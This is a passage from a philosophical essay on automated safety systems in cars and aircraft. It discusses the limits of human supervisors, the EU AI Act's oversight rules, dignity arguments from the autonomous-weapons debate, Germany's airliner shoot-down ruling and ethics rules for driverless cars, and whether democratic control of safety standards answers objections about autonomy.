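
Green's argument shows that a supervisor's presence should not count as evidence that a system is safe. Green wants agencies to demonstrate that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Walter (2023) reaches the same conclusion, citing an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm. Supervisors can still be useful. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely.

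Walter was criticising the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which he thought ignored human error in supervision. That was a little harsh, because the draft already mentioned automation bias. Article 14 of the final Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

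This is much better than requiring a human to be present, and most of it matches what tracing requires of a supervisor. Its weakest part is awareness. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and the drivers on the test track had heard about the car's limits, but many of them still went along with the machine's mistakes.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in certain listed fields, such as hiring and road traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval rules and only requires the Commission to take human oversight into account when it adds to those rules. Article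 14 could therefore apply to software that sets variable speed limits on a motorway, but it would not apply to the car that enforces them.

### Safeguard or shield

Bainbridge described the monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the skills the responsibility requires. She knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there to stop them, apparently because they preferred the extra work to watching a machine do it.

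A supervisor's job can respect her dignity if she is able to do it. Germany's technical supervisor role for driverless cars is promising because the car has already stopped when she has to approve or refuse a manoeuvre. She has time to look at the situation, and she may have information the software lacks, such as what a police officer's gesture means. The decision is then really hers, and it is fair to ask her to explain it. The job would no longer respect her dignity if her employer gave her so many cars that she could only press "approve".

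In Britain, the user-in-charge of a self-driving car has an immunity that protects her from being wrongly blamed, but its value depends on how long she has to respond to a request to take over. If drivers can need 25 seconds, a ten-second limit would make some ordinary people offenders.

A supervisor is a shield when a company keeps her mainly so that she will take the blame. On Kant's account, this is wrong because the company uses her for a purpose she could not share if she knew about it, much as someone who makes a lying promise uses the person who believes it. Paying her more would not make this acceptable, just as it would not be acceptable to pay someone to go to prison in the chairman's place.

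One way to tell whether a supervisor is there for safety or to shield the company from liability is to imagine the system without her. If it would be just as safe but the company would be easier to sue, she is there as a shield. Vasquez is a borderline case. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and was relying on her to brake, so the car would have been much more dangerous without her. But Uber did little to make sure she could do the job.

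## Machines that decide who is put at risk

A driver who hands over a safety task can object to what she has lost, while a pedestrian in front of the car can object that his life depends on a machine's decisions. A driverless car that brakes too late cannot understand what a life is worth. Some philosophers and lawyers believe that leaving life-and-death decisions to such a machine violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if it kills fewer people than human beings would.

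### An objection from the weapons debate

The objection to letting machines decide who is put at risk comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set it out in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if such weapons could obey the laws of war and save lives overall. If it is, nothing else could justify using them. He thought that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death. Machines cannot do this because they "lack morality and mortality". A machine built to meet the legal minimum also cannot show more mercy than the law requires, as human soldiers can.

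The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to kill, so any death that a machine decides on is arbitrary. In a passage that Brownsword quotes, Asaro says that a killing must be intentional to be meaningful, and that a meaningless death significantly diminishes the victim's dignity.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have a practical reason to appeal to dignity. As Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, if the complaint is that the weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, a weapon that can becomes acceptable. An objection based on dignity would still apply however much the technology improved. With self-driving cars, too, an objection based on how often they crash gets weaker as they get safer.

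Critics ask why the alternatives to autonomous weapons are any more respectful. An artillery shell does not grasp the value of life, and the gunner who fires it may never find out whom it killed. A careless soldier who shoots at a noise in the dark could grasp that value but gives it no thought. Brownsword asks whether being killed by an unmanned drone is less dignified than being slaughtered by machine-gun fire. One answer is that a human chose to fire the shell, but a human also chose to launch the autonomous weapon, and neither chose the particular victim. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that opponents of these weapons have struggled to explain the moral difference.

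Some supporters of a ban accept part of this criticism. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but concludes that other weapons do too and that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow thinks the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

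### Killing without consciousness

Lim (2019) says in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting that a weapon threatens dignity begs the question. Critics who object on these grounds need to explain what the machine lacks and why that matters to the victim. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, suggests that the missing property is consciousness. A weapon has no experiences, so it cannot appreciate that its target has a point of view, even though a sophisticated weapon might do more to preserve life than a frightened soldier who fires to save himself.

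Haiden thinks this is the best way to state the objection, but none of the arguments he examines convinces him that such killing necessarily violates dignity. Heyns feared that people who can kill by pressing a button will come to see their enemies as vermin, and Haiden replies that this might happen but does not have to. Another argument is that the victim cannot plead with a machine. Haiden answers that a machine programmed to accept surrender could be more reliable than a soldier, who might abuse his prisoner. He takes more seriously the argument that sending a machine to kill someone expresses disrespect, and compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. But the pianist might be glad of the review if the critic has many readers, so the choice can be interpreted in different ways.

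The theologian Bernhard Koch defends a more limited claim in Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*. He expects most people would prefer a robot to remove their appendix if robots had better results. But surgery is meant to help the patient, while killing usually doesn't benefit the person killed. Koch thinks a killer should at least be aware of killing a human being, and for a machine without consciousness, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones. He admits that his argument rests on a moral intuition and may be shaky, and he advises campaigners to emphasise the security risks of autonomous weapons.

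### From weapons to brakes

A safety system does not aim at anyone, so much of the objection does not apply to it. Asaro's version fits cars least well, because hardly any road deaths are intended. If only intended deaths were meaningful, a man run over on purpose would die with more dignity than a man killed by a driver who skidded on ice.

Koch's requirement of awareness does not fit road deaths much better. A lorry driver who turns across a cyclist without seeing her is not aware of killing anyone. He may be negligent, but what he owed her was to look before turning. An automatic brake is also more like Koch's robot surgeon than like a weapon, since its purpose is to protect the people in front of it. (The comparison is imperfect, because the patient agreed to the operation and the pedestrian agreed to nothing.)

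Haiden says his conclusions apply wherever systems without consciousness gain the power to kill. He excludes software whose decisions lead to a death only indirectly, such as a hiring program that rejects a desperate applicant who then takes his own life. Most of what a driverless car does is closer to the hiring program than to a weapon, because its software decides how hard to brake rather than who should die.

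The argument about disrespect also applies to cars if it is directed at the people who build and approve them. If a company knowingly accepts dangers to pedestrians that it would never accept for its passengers, pedestrians can reasonably question whether it respects them. The objection to weapons applies more directly to a car programmed to choose whom to hit when it cannot avoid a crash. The closest legal precedent for that choice concerns airliners.

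### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man took control of a light aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was a confused man acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Six people who often flew challenged the law because it would let the state kill them although they had done nothing wrong.

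In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared void Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose, and that shooting down innocent passengers violated their right to life and their dignity. The passengers are helpless, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. The court held that the state would do the same if it shot them down to save others, because it would be deciding on its own authority that they should die.

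The court called the idea that, by boarding, passengers consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers would die soon anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. Besides, nobody on the ground could be sure that they would die. A pilots' association had told the court that fighter crews can see little of what is happening on board, and the passengers might do something that made shooting unnecessary. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

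The dignity ruling has limits. The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers on board. Holding attackers responsible for their own choices treats them as subjects, and they can save themselves by turning away. The court left open whether someone who gave the order to shoot despite the ruling would be guilty of a crime, and whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened the existence of the state.

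The court's claim that the passengers would be "killed as a means to save others" is questionable, because their deaths would contribute nothing to the rescue. Shooting down the plane would protect people on the ground just as well if it had no passengers. A better explanation of the wrong is that the state would knowingly kill particular innocent people who were not part of the threat.

Under the judgment, a conscious decision-maker is not enough to protect the victim's dignity. A minister fully aware of what a life is worth would have given the order, and the court still found a violation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the main problem is a machine's lack of understanding.

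### Rules 8 and 9

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving applied the judgment to cars. It says in Rule 8 that engineers cannot program a decision between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question, because such decisions depend too much on the situation. Under German law, a driver acts unlawfully if she kills one person to save several, but a court may find afterwards that she was not culpable. The commission thinks that programmers cannot turn this kind of finding, made in retrospect about one person, into a general rule. It suggests that an independent public agency should collect the lessons of real accidents.

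Rule 9 prohibits software from choosing victims by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition, regardless of whom survey respondents would rather spare. Germany's 2021 Act includes a similar ban. Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and says that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not. But it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

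These rules seem to conflict, since a program that reduces the number of injuries has to count people. The commission answers that adopting a policy in advance is different from choosing between known people. If programming lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in everyone's interests, including those of the people who later die, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces everyone's risk although it harms a few people whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

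The members could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the car can only decide how many to save. They thought it reasonable to save as many as possible, but recommended further study.

### Ten deaths or six

An example town of 100,000 people illustrates the commission's distinction. Nearly everyone both walks and rides in driverless cars, and ten people a year die in collisions involving these cars. A software update makes the cars brake earlier, which reduces the expected deaths to six. It also makes them wait slightly longer before braking hard for an object they haven't identified, because vehicles behind them sometimes crash into them when they stop suddenly. This delay saves one passenger a year but leads to one more pedestrian death, so the total remains six.

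Whether pedestrians are safer overall depends on who was dying before the update. The table shows two possible starting points, with passenger deaths first and pedestrian deaths second.

| Town | Before the update | Earlier braking only | Earlier braking and delay | Pedestrians' risk after the full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Down 20% |
| B | 7 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Up 33% |

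In Town A the update lowers everyone's risk, by 60% for passengers and 20% for pedestrians. It makes sense to require that nobody's risk should rise, rather than that everyone's should fall equally. The commission did write of reducing risk "in equal measure", and on a strict reading this update would fail, but that reading would also count against seat belts, which protect only the people in the car.

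Town B's update fails even this weaker requirement. A woman who rides and walks benefits, because her yearly risk falls from 10 in 100,000 to 6. But the yearly risk to a man who only walks rises from 3 in 100,000 to 4, so the town cannot tell him the update is in his interest. He also has a complaint under Rule 9, because he takes no part in creating the risk.

The delay is hard to defend in either town, because it saves no lives overall and shifts a death from people who chose to ride to people who did not. Engineers should remove it if they can do so without losing the benefit of earlier braking. If they can't, pedestrians in Town A are still better off with the update. Town B could lower the speed limit on streets where many people walk until pedestrians' risk is no higher than it was before the update.

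Neither version of the update selects a victim, because the engineers do not know which pedestrians will die and the software does not recognise the shape ahead as a person. The situation is different if a car's brakes fail as it approaches three people on a crossing, and it can avoid them only by mounting the pavement and killing a man standing there. If the software compares three deaths with one and swerves, it selects him, although he was in hardly any danger a moment earlier.

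The commission rejects a rule that tells cars to swerve, although a supporter could defend the rule with the commission's own argument about advance risk. Before people know where they will be standing, each is three times as likely to be on the crossing as on the pavement, so the rule would lower everyone's risk, just as the update does in Town A. The airliner judgment supports the commission's position. A law that allows the state to shoot down hijacked planes could also lower most people's risk in advance, but the court still found that it violated the passengers' dignity. On this view, an advance benefit is not enough to justify a policy that works by directing lethal force at a particular innocent person.

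The distinction can be subtle. If the software had recognised the shape as a pedestrian and still delayed braking to protect the car's passengers, it would have put a known person at risk even though the car stayed in its lane.

Nida-Rümelin, who with Hevelke proposed sharing the cost of crashes among users, spoke to the commission about such dilemmas. In *Digital Humanism*, a later book with Nathalie Weidenfeld, he objects to software that weighs human lives against one another. He thinks that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them for the sake of a better overall outcome, and that a program which only looks for the best overall outcome cannot respect those limits. This is a strong objection to the rule about swerving but a weaker one to a braking policy, because engineers cannot avoid distributing risk when they set how soon a car brakes. Any setting makes some people safer than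 others, whether or not the engineers compare the results.

### What the accounts of dignity imply

The accounts of dignity mostly agree about Town A and disagree about the other two cases.

| Account | Town A: everyone's risk falls | Town B: some pedestrians' risk rises | The car swerves into the man on the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | No violation, since everyone can share the purpose | Possible violation, since someone who only walks cannot share the purpose of the delay | Probably a violation, although his death is not what saves the others |
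| Waldron | No violation | Violation if the town thinks pedestrians matter less | Violation if the software ranks people; less clear if it only counts them |
| Object formula | No violation | Probably none, but the state must protect pedestrians | Violation if the state authorises it |
| Brownsword's HD1 (conditions of moral choice) | No violation if the community has debated it | No violation if the community has debated it | No violation if the community has debated it |
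| Brownsword's HD2a (rights) | No violation | Probably a violation of the pedestrians' right to safety | Probably a violation of his right to life |
| Brownsword's HD2b (duties) | No violation | Depends on what people owe one another | Depends on whether they owe one another such a sacrifice |

Here too, the verdicts would be the same without a machine, for instance if a company taught human chauffeurs to brake late or to swerve. Waldron's account comes closest to making the machine itself matter, since someone could argue that being killed by a lesser entity insults a person of high rank. Sharkey reports that the critic Ariadna Pop considered this argument but noted that opponents of autonomous weapons do not use it. It would not help them much, because a falling branch is also a lesser entity, and being killed by one is not an insult.

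### A decision made at the design stage

Brownsword thinks the designers of a driverless car, and the community that gave it a social licence, keep their moral responsibility if the car behaves as they judged it should, even when it kills someone. He thinks it is a mistake to ask instead whether a human being was in control at the time. He applies the same test to autonomous weapons, although he thinks any war is likely to damage the conditions that moral life depends on.

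This reply works better for cars than for weapons. When Heyns presented his report, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter," according to the UN News article *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. A commander often has time to think about a target, and an autonomous weapon may remove that time. A driver about to crash acts on instinct within a second or two, while a car's designers have months, so automating the car can mean that people think more carefully about who might be hurt.

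Brownsword is less convincing about what the designers should decide. He thinks there are only two plausible views of killing one person to save several, that it is right and that it is no worse than letting the several die. On either view, designers may program cars to minimise deaths. But the German commission holds a third view, that killing an uninvolved person is wrong even if it saves more lives, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss that as implausible.

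He does accept that people can reasonably disagree when the numbers are equal, as when a car in a tunnel must kill either its passenger or a child. He suggests that each user might confirm the standard setting or enter her own moral view. This would partly answer the commission's worry that a programmer might decide that a passenger must die when a driver could have made that choice himself. But the objection to any personal right to set the car's values still applies, because someone else, here the child, bears the risk.

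The design-stage reply also assumes that designers know what they have decided. If engineers wrote the braking delay into the software as a number, such as 0.3 seconds, they could publish it and pedestrians could object. But suppose a neural network learned when to brake, and the car now brakes late for unidentified shapes when a lorry is close behind. The engineers cannot state this policy and may not know it exists, so nobody has judged it acceptable. Brownsword himself mentions that AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, surprised its developers by how well it played. Heyns made a related point about weapons, which so many people help to build that probably none of them will understand how all the parts interact.

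Engineers can still test the version they release by running it through simulated encounters and counting the people it hits. If it hits 40 pedestrians per million encounters with a lorry close behind, and 20 per million in otherwise identical encounters without one, the engineers have measured the effect of the delay, even if they can't find its cause in the network. Releasing the car would then be a real decision, and they could answer to pedestrians for it. If they never ran the test, they decided only to trust the training, and Brownsword's reply is much weaker.

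Tests like this are good at showing how a system distributes risk, but much worse at showing what it would do in a rare dilemma. If a car goes through 1,000 different simulated dilemmas and never chooses a victim by age, it could still do so in up to about 0.3% of real dilemmas (at 95% confidence), even if the simulated ones are a fair sample. They may not be a fair sample, since nobody can list all the ways a crash might happen.

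Rule 18 allows self-learning systems to control a vehicle only if they meet the commission's safety requirements and do not undermine its other rules. One way to comply would be to add a simple rule that the system cannot override, such as braking as hard as possible when a crash is unavoidable and never mounting the pavement. The car would sometimes kill three people when it could have killed one. But engineers could state the rule and test whether the car follows it, and people on the pavement would know that the car would not swerve into them to spare others.

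## The argument from democratic control of safety standards

If engineers can state how a car brakes and test whether it does so, citizens can decide how it should brake. This possibility is the basis of a reply to the complaints about dignity and autonomy. On this view, a driver whose car holds her to a limit has nothing to resent if she and her fellow citizens chose the limit. The argument runs as follows:

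1. A person governs herself if the rules that bind her are ones she helps to make, on equal terms with everyone else they bind.
2. Citizens help to make a safety standard if they control it, directly or through representatives who answer to them.
3. A machine that meets the standard carries out the citizens' judgment and adds none of its own.
4. So a driver whose car holds her to the standard still governs herself.
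5. Handing a task to a machine offends dignity or autonomy only if it subjects someone to a will she has no share in.
6. So handing over a safety task need not offend either, as long as citizens control the standard.

Premise 3 is true of only some machines. A fixed speed limiter with an accurate map adds no judgment, but a neural network that has learned to brake late for unidentified shapes may follow a policy no citizen ever considered. Most of the dispute is about premises 1 and 5, which have a long history.

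### Rousseau, Kant, Habermas and the social licence

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked how people could live under laws and remain as free as before. He answered that obeying a law one has given oneself is freedom, and that a whole people can give itself laws if the laws come from everyone and apply to everyone. He did not think representatives could do this for them, and wrote that the English were free only while electing members of Parliament. Modern safety standards are usually two steps removed from lawmaking by the people themselves, because the people elect a parliament, which then gives officials the power to write the standards.

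Kant defended a less demanding version of the idea. In a 1793 essay, he treated the social contract as a test for lawmakers, who should pass only laws that a whole people could agree to. A law that gives one class hereditary privileges fails. A law requiring a limiter in every car would pass the test, though an exemption for ministers' cars probably would not. But the test doesn't require a vote, so a considerate monarch could satisfy it.

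Jürgen Habermas restored the need for real participation in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He argued that citizens are free under the law if they can see themselves as having made the rules they must obey. He held that a rule is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Parliaments can only approximate such a discussion, so he treated a majority decision as provisional, and the losing side may still persuade people to reverse it.

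Brownsword applies similar thinking to machines through a "social licence", by which a community judges in advance what its machines should do. He likens the licence to a social contract and says the community can later revoke it. He proposes a national commission to inform and encourage the community's debate, but leaves open who should sit on it. He also concedes that it is "perhaps optimistic" to assume that cars will comply with the licence.

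### Which complaints the argument answers

The argument is a good reply to the complaint that a limiter insults drivers. A driver could suspect officials of thinking her childish if they imposed it on a public that had no say, but if she and her neighbours chose it, they were guarding against lapses they know they all have. Her vote also counts as much as anyone else's, as Waldron's account of dignity as an equal rank would require.

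The democratic argument does less for personal autonomy. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes the question "Who governs me?" from "How far does government interfere with me?" A democracy that regulated what its citizens ate for breakfast could interfere with them more than a dictator who left them alone. The democratic argument addresses the first question, but a driver who wants to choose her own speed is concerned with the second. Having one vote among millions does not restore a choice that was entirely hers. Premise 5 is therefore too strong, because a rule can restrict someone's autonomy even if she helped make it. Whether the restriction is justified depends on what it achieves, such as protecting the people she might hit.

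The argument only partly answers the complaint about responsibility. If citizens approved the standard, they and their representatives can be asked to defend it. A man whose wife died under a driverless taxi can ask his member of parliament why the law allowed cars to brake so late. But voters did not choose the gap in the training data that made the taxi mistake her for a parked bicycle. And a company should not be able to say that the public accepted the risk if the public had only the company's own account of it.

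### Author and addressee

The driver also used to apply the rule herself. Günther gives a reason to think that a vote cannot replace this. He argues that in a democracy, an autonomous person should be both author and addressee of the law. She cannot be both at once but must be able to switch between the roles. She gives reasons for a rule as its author, knowing that she cannot foresee every case. When she is the addressee, she can demand reasons from those who made it, but also has to use her own judgment and motivate herself to comply.

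A fixed limiter takes away only part of the driver's role as an addressee of the law. She can still ask why the limit is 50 and say publicly that it should be 60, but she no longer applies the limit herself. Habermas thought that the law should let people obey merely to avoid a fine, but should also make it possible to obey out of respect. A limiter holds her to 50 whether or not she is convinced by the reasons for it, so neither motive affects whether she complies.

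Someone could reply that the driver applied the rule in advance, when she voted for it. The comparison with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, suits a driver who voted yes. But she voted on a general rule, and applying it includes noticing situations that the people who wrote it didn't have in mind, which no voter can do years ahead. Those who apply a rule also learn things its writers need to know, for instance that a limit makes no sense on one stretch of road after the school there has closed.

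Democratic control therefore restores citizens' role in making the rule, but not fully their role in applying it. How much this matters depends on how many rules citizens make but don't apply. They already help to make laws on aircraft maintenance and bank reserves that most of them will never apply, and few people think this makes them less self-governing. Günther's requirement is more plausible for the legal system as a whole than for each rule in it. If citizens still apply most of the laws that govern their daily lives, one limiter does little to reduce their ability to switch between making laws and applying them.

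### The outvoted 40%

Suppose a country holds a referendum on putting a fixed speed limiter in every new car, and 60% vote in favour. The argument is easiest for the majority to accept. The other 40% also took part, but they must now follow a rule they rejected.

Rousseau had a notorious answer. He thought that voters were being asked what the general will was, so people who lost had simply been mistaken about it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, later worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Assume that the question has a correct answer, that either answer is equally likely beforehand, and that each voter independently has a probability *p* of getting it right. If the majority has *d* more votes than the minority, the odds that the majority is right are

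(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*d*

If *p* is only 0.51 and 100 voters split 60–40, the majority has about a 69% chance of being right. If 1,000 voters split 600–400, that chance rises to over 99.9%.

The assumptions behind this result rarely hold. Voters who read the same newspapers do not make independent mistakes, and if *p* is 0.49, then by the same formula a large majority is almost certainly wrong. There is also no single correct answer to how much freedom on the road is worth giving up to prevent a death, so the 40% may agree with the majority about every fact and still vote no.

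It is therefore better to admit that the minority disagreed and ask why the rule may still bind them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) that people make such decisions together, so neither a moral theory nor a survey can settle them on its own. He asks whether a majority's endorsement is enough to justify forcing everyone else to comply. A common answer is that people who must share the roads need one rule, and that counting each vote equally is a fair way to choose it when they disagree.

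Ordinary traffic law already relies on this answer. In 1955 about 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right. Parliament ordered the switch anyway in 1963, and it took place in 1967. Swedes who preferred the left had to comply. They could vote out the politicians responsible at the next election, but they could not reasonably ask to keep driving on the left in the meantime.

An outvoted driver has most of the same options under a fixed limiter as under an ordinary speed limit:

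| What she can do | Speed limit on a sign | Fixed limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Demand reasons and campaign for repeal | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge the rule in court | Yes, sometimes by contesting a fine | Only if a court will hear her without a fine |
| Exceed the limit in an emergency and plead necessity | Yes | No |
| Exceed it in protest and accept the fine | Yes | No, though she could illegally disable the limiter |

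The law never gave her a right to speed, so she is protesting only the loss of the option. The emergency is different, because many legal systems would have excused her for speeding then. The 40% can therefore fairly ask for an emergency override, and the majority gives up little by agreeing.

They can also ask the majority to explain its reasons, apply the limiter to its own cars and review the results after a few years. If the limiter was supposed to halve deaths on rural roads and they fell by only 3%, some people who voted yes may change their minds. Just over one in six yes voters would have to do so to reverse the vote.

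### People without a vote and limits on the majority

Premise 1 does not cover people who live with a safety standard but had no vote on it. A seven-year-old who walks to school has more at stake in the speed of passing cars than most voters do. A foreign nurse who has lived in the country for 15 years has to drive a car with a limiter, and people not yet born may inherit the standard.

These people need not object to the limiter, and the child is safer with it. If adults rejected it, she would bear the risk without having had a vote. The lack of a vote is therefore a problem for any decision about road safety, including a decision to change nothing.

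Habermas's principle covers everyone a rule may affect, so adults have to consider whether the child could agree to the rule. This protects the child only if they consider the question honestly. Kant denied women and servants the vote but thought laws could still be just to them, because they could have agreed to those laws. Judging what people would accept is a poor substitute for asking them, and it should be a last resort for those who cannot speak for themselves. The nurse can speak for herself, so a government could at least consult her.

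Later generations can repeal a standard, and the cars built to it wear out within a couple of decades. Changes to the roads themselves, such as removing signs because no car needed them, would be harder to undo. People who had never driven without a limiter might also struggle to imagine doing so. A legislature could make reversal easier by maintaining the older arrangements for a while.

A country's own citizens may also need protection from its majority. The same 60% could vote to require fixed limiters only in immigrants' cars, which would deny the immigrants equal standing even if they had a fair vote. A standard can therefore offend dignity even when citizens control it.

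The German ruling on hijacked airliners confirms this, because the court struck down a law that an elected parliament had passed. In Germany, not even a constitutional amendment may override the principle that human dignity is inviolable.

Brownsword thinks regulators should treat a proposal in a democratic debate as wholly unreasonable if it would use machines in a way that might damage the basic conditions of human life, agency or moral choice. He accepts that people will disagree about what those conditions are. Someone then has to decide, and if a court or an international agency does so, citizens' control of the standard is deliberately incomplete.

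### Forty million answers

Citizens can control a standard only if someone can find out what they want. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), visitors saw 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car had to kill one of two people or groups (sometimes including pets), and chose which it should kill. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing legally.

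Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. The site had collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely participants were to spare one kind of character than its opposite. The difference was 0.58 for people over pets, 0.51 for larger groups over smaller ones and 0.49 for the young over the old. A difference of 0.51 means participants spared the larger group roughly three times in four. Participants also favoured people who were obeying the law and people of high social status (both 0.35), but hardly distinguished between pedestrians and passengers (0.10).

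The size of this sample does not make it representative. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, and people who enjoy puzzles about driverless cars may differ from others. Collecting more answers from the same kinds of people would not correct this. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that the researchers grouped countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters but found no distinct African cluster because few people in Africa took part.

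The available answers also affected the results. Participants had to prefer one victim to the other. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) ran smaller studies that also let people choose to treat both sides equally. In a study of 843 Americans, 61.1% chose to treat children and elderly people equally, and 38.8% chose to save the children. Awad and colleagues replied that over half a million visitors to their site had been able to use sliders to adjust a summary of their preferences, and that the strong preferences remained. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors did not want to contradict the choices they had just made.

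It is unclear whether people still prefer to save more lives when they are offered the third option. Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6% of people in the same American study wanted to save more lives and 17.9% wanted equal treatment, but Hölzer thinks they swapped the two figures. An earlier study by Bigman and Gray, in which 60% wanted to save more lives, makes the figures as reported more plausible. However, Paulo and colleagues also say that obeying the law was the only factor for which people did not favour equality, which fits Hölzer's reading. No government should rely on either figure until someone has checked it against the original data.

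### Why counting preferences is not enough

In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, Lazar and Klein (2018) object that a survey records what people choose but not why. They say democracy depends on mutual justification, in which citizens give one another reasons. A driver who had killed someone could not justify it by saying that most people would have done the same, and neither can a car company.

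They also point out that real cars face risks, while the Moral Machine showed certain deaths. Suppose a car has to choose between a 10% risk of killing a child and a 50% risk of killing a pensioner. If the child's death counts as *k* times as bad, the two options are equally bad when

0.1 × *k* = 0.5

that is, when *k* is 5. A survey in which three-quarters of people would save the child says nothing about whether *k* is 1.1 or 20. Every participant might think that the child's life matters only slightly more, in which case the car should take the smaller risk of killing the child.

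Paulo and colleagues defend a limited use of such surveys against the philosopher John Harris, who called the Moral Machine useless and said that nobody finds moral truth by voting. They argue that legislatures can legitimately consider public preferences when making new law, as long as they respect constitutional rights. There is also little evidence that professional philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable than anyone else's. But Paulo and colleagues accept that lawmakers must be able to dismiss some preferences. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes to save the elderly, the result may show only which group is larger.

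This defence seems right if the discussion starts with a survey. If people strongly prefer saving more lives, lawmakers would have a reason to explain why they chose a different rule. The Moral Machine also found a preference for saving executives over homeless people, and lawmakers should explain why they are ignoring it.

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) argue more boldly in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the public has to decide in advance whom cars should save. According to Hölzer, they favour policies that reflect public preferences and fit established moral theories, and they use human rights to break ties. For example, survey results conflict on whether to favour the young. Utilitarians might favour them because they have more life ahead, while Kantians would refuse. The right to equality then breaks the tie, so the car should ignore age. Hölzer objects that they do not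 explain how to weigh preferences against theories, and that human rights may exclude some policies without showing which of the rest to choose.

His main criticism is technical. Present cars cannot reliably recognise a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot even count the people in front of them. Swerving also creates dangers that the car cannot predict well, so he concludes that it should normally brake. (Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote as a doctoral researcher, and braking is also the easiest rule for a manufacturer to follow.)

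If he is right, the public has been answering the wrong questions. A vote to save children first has no effect on a car that can't tell a child from a short adult. But children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and somebody has to decide how much less reliably a car may detect children than adults. Citizens could discuss that question sensibly, and engineers could test whether a car met the standard citizens chose.

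Methods of consulting the public differ in how well they suit such questions:

| Method | Who takes part | Do they give reasons? | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey | Volunteers | Rarely | No |
| Opinion poll | A representative sample | Rarely | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Perhaps 100 people chosen by lot | Yes, after hearing evidence | Usually not |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | In the campaign, but not on the ballot | Often |
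| Parliament | Elected representatives | Yes, in debate | Yes |

A citizens' assembly seems the best of these for working out how much risk is acceptable, because its members have time to understand what the cars can do. Ireland used one, with 99 citizens and a chair, to consider abortion before its 2018 referendum. But 99 people cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, so a parliament or the voters still have to decide.

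### Contesting a rule that nobody can break

In the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the democratic argument, citizens do not have to write every rule. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A law can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they control the power behind it. For Pettit, elections are only part of this control. Citizens must also be able to contest what the government does, somewhat as an editor can challenge a text she did not write.

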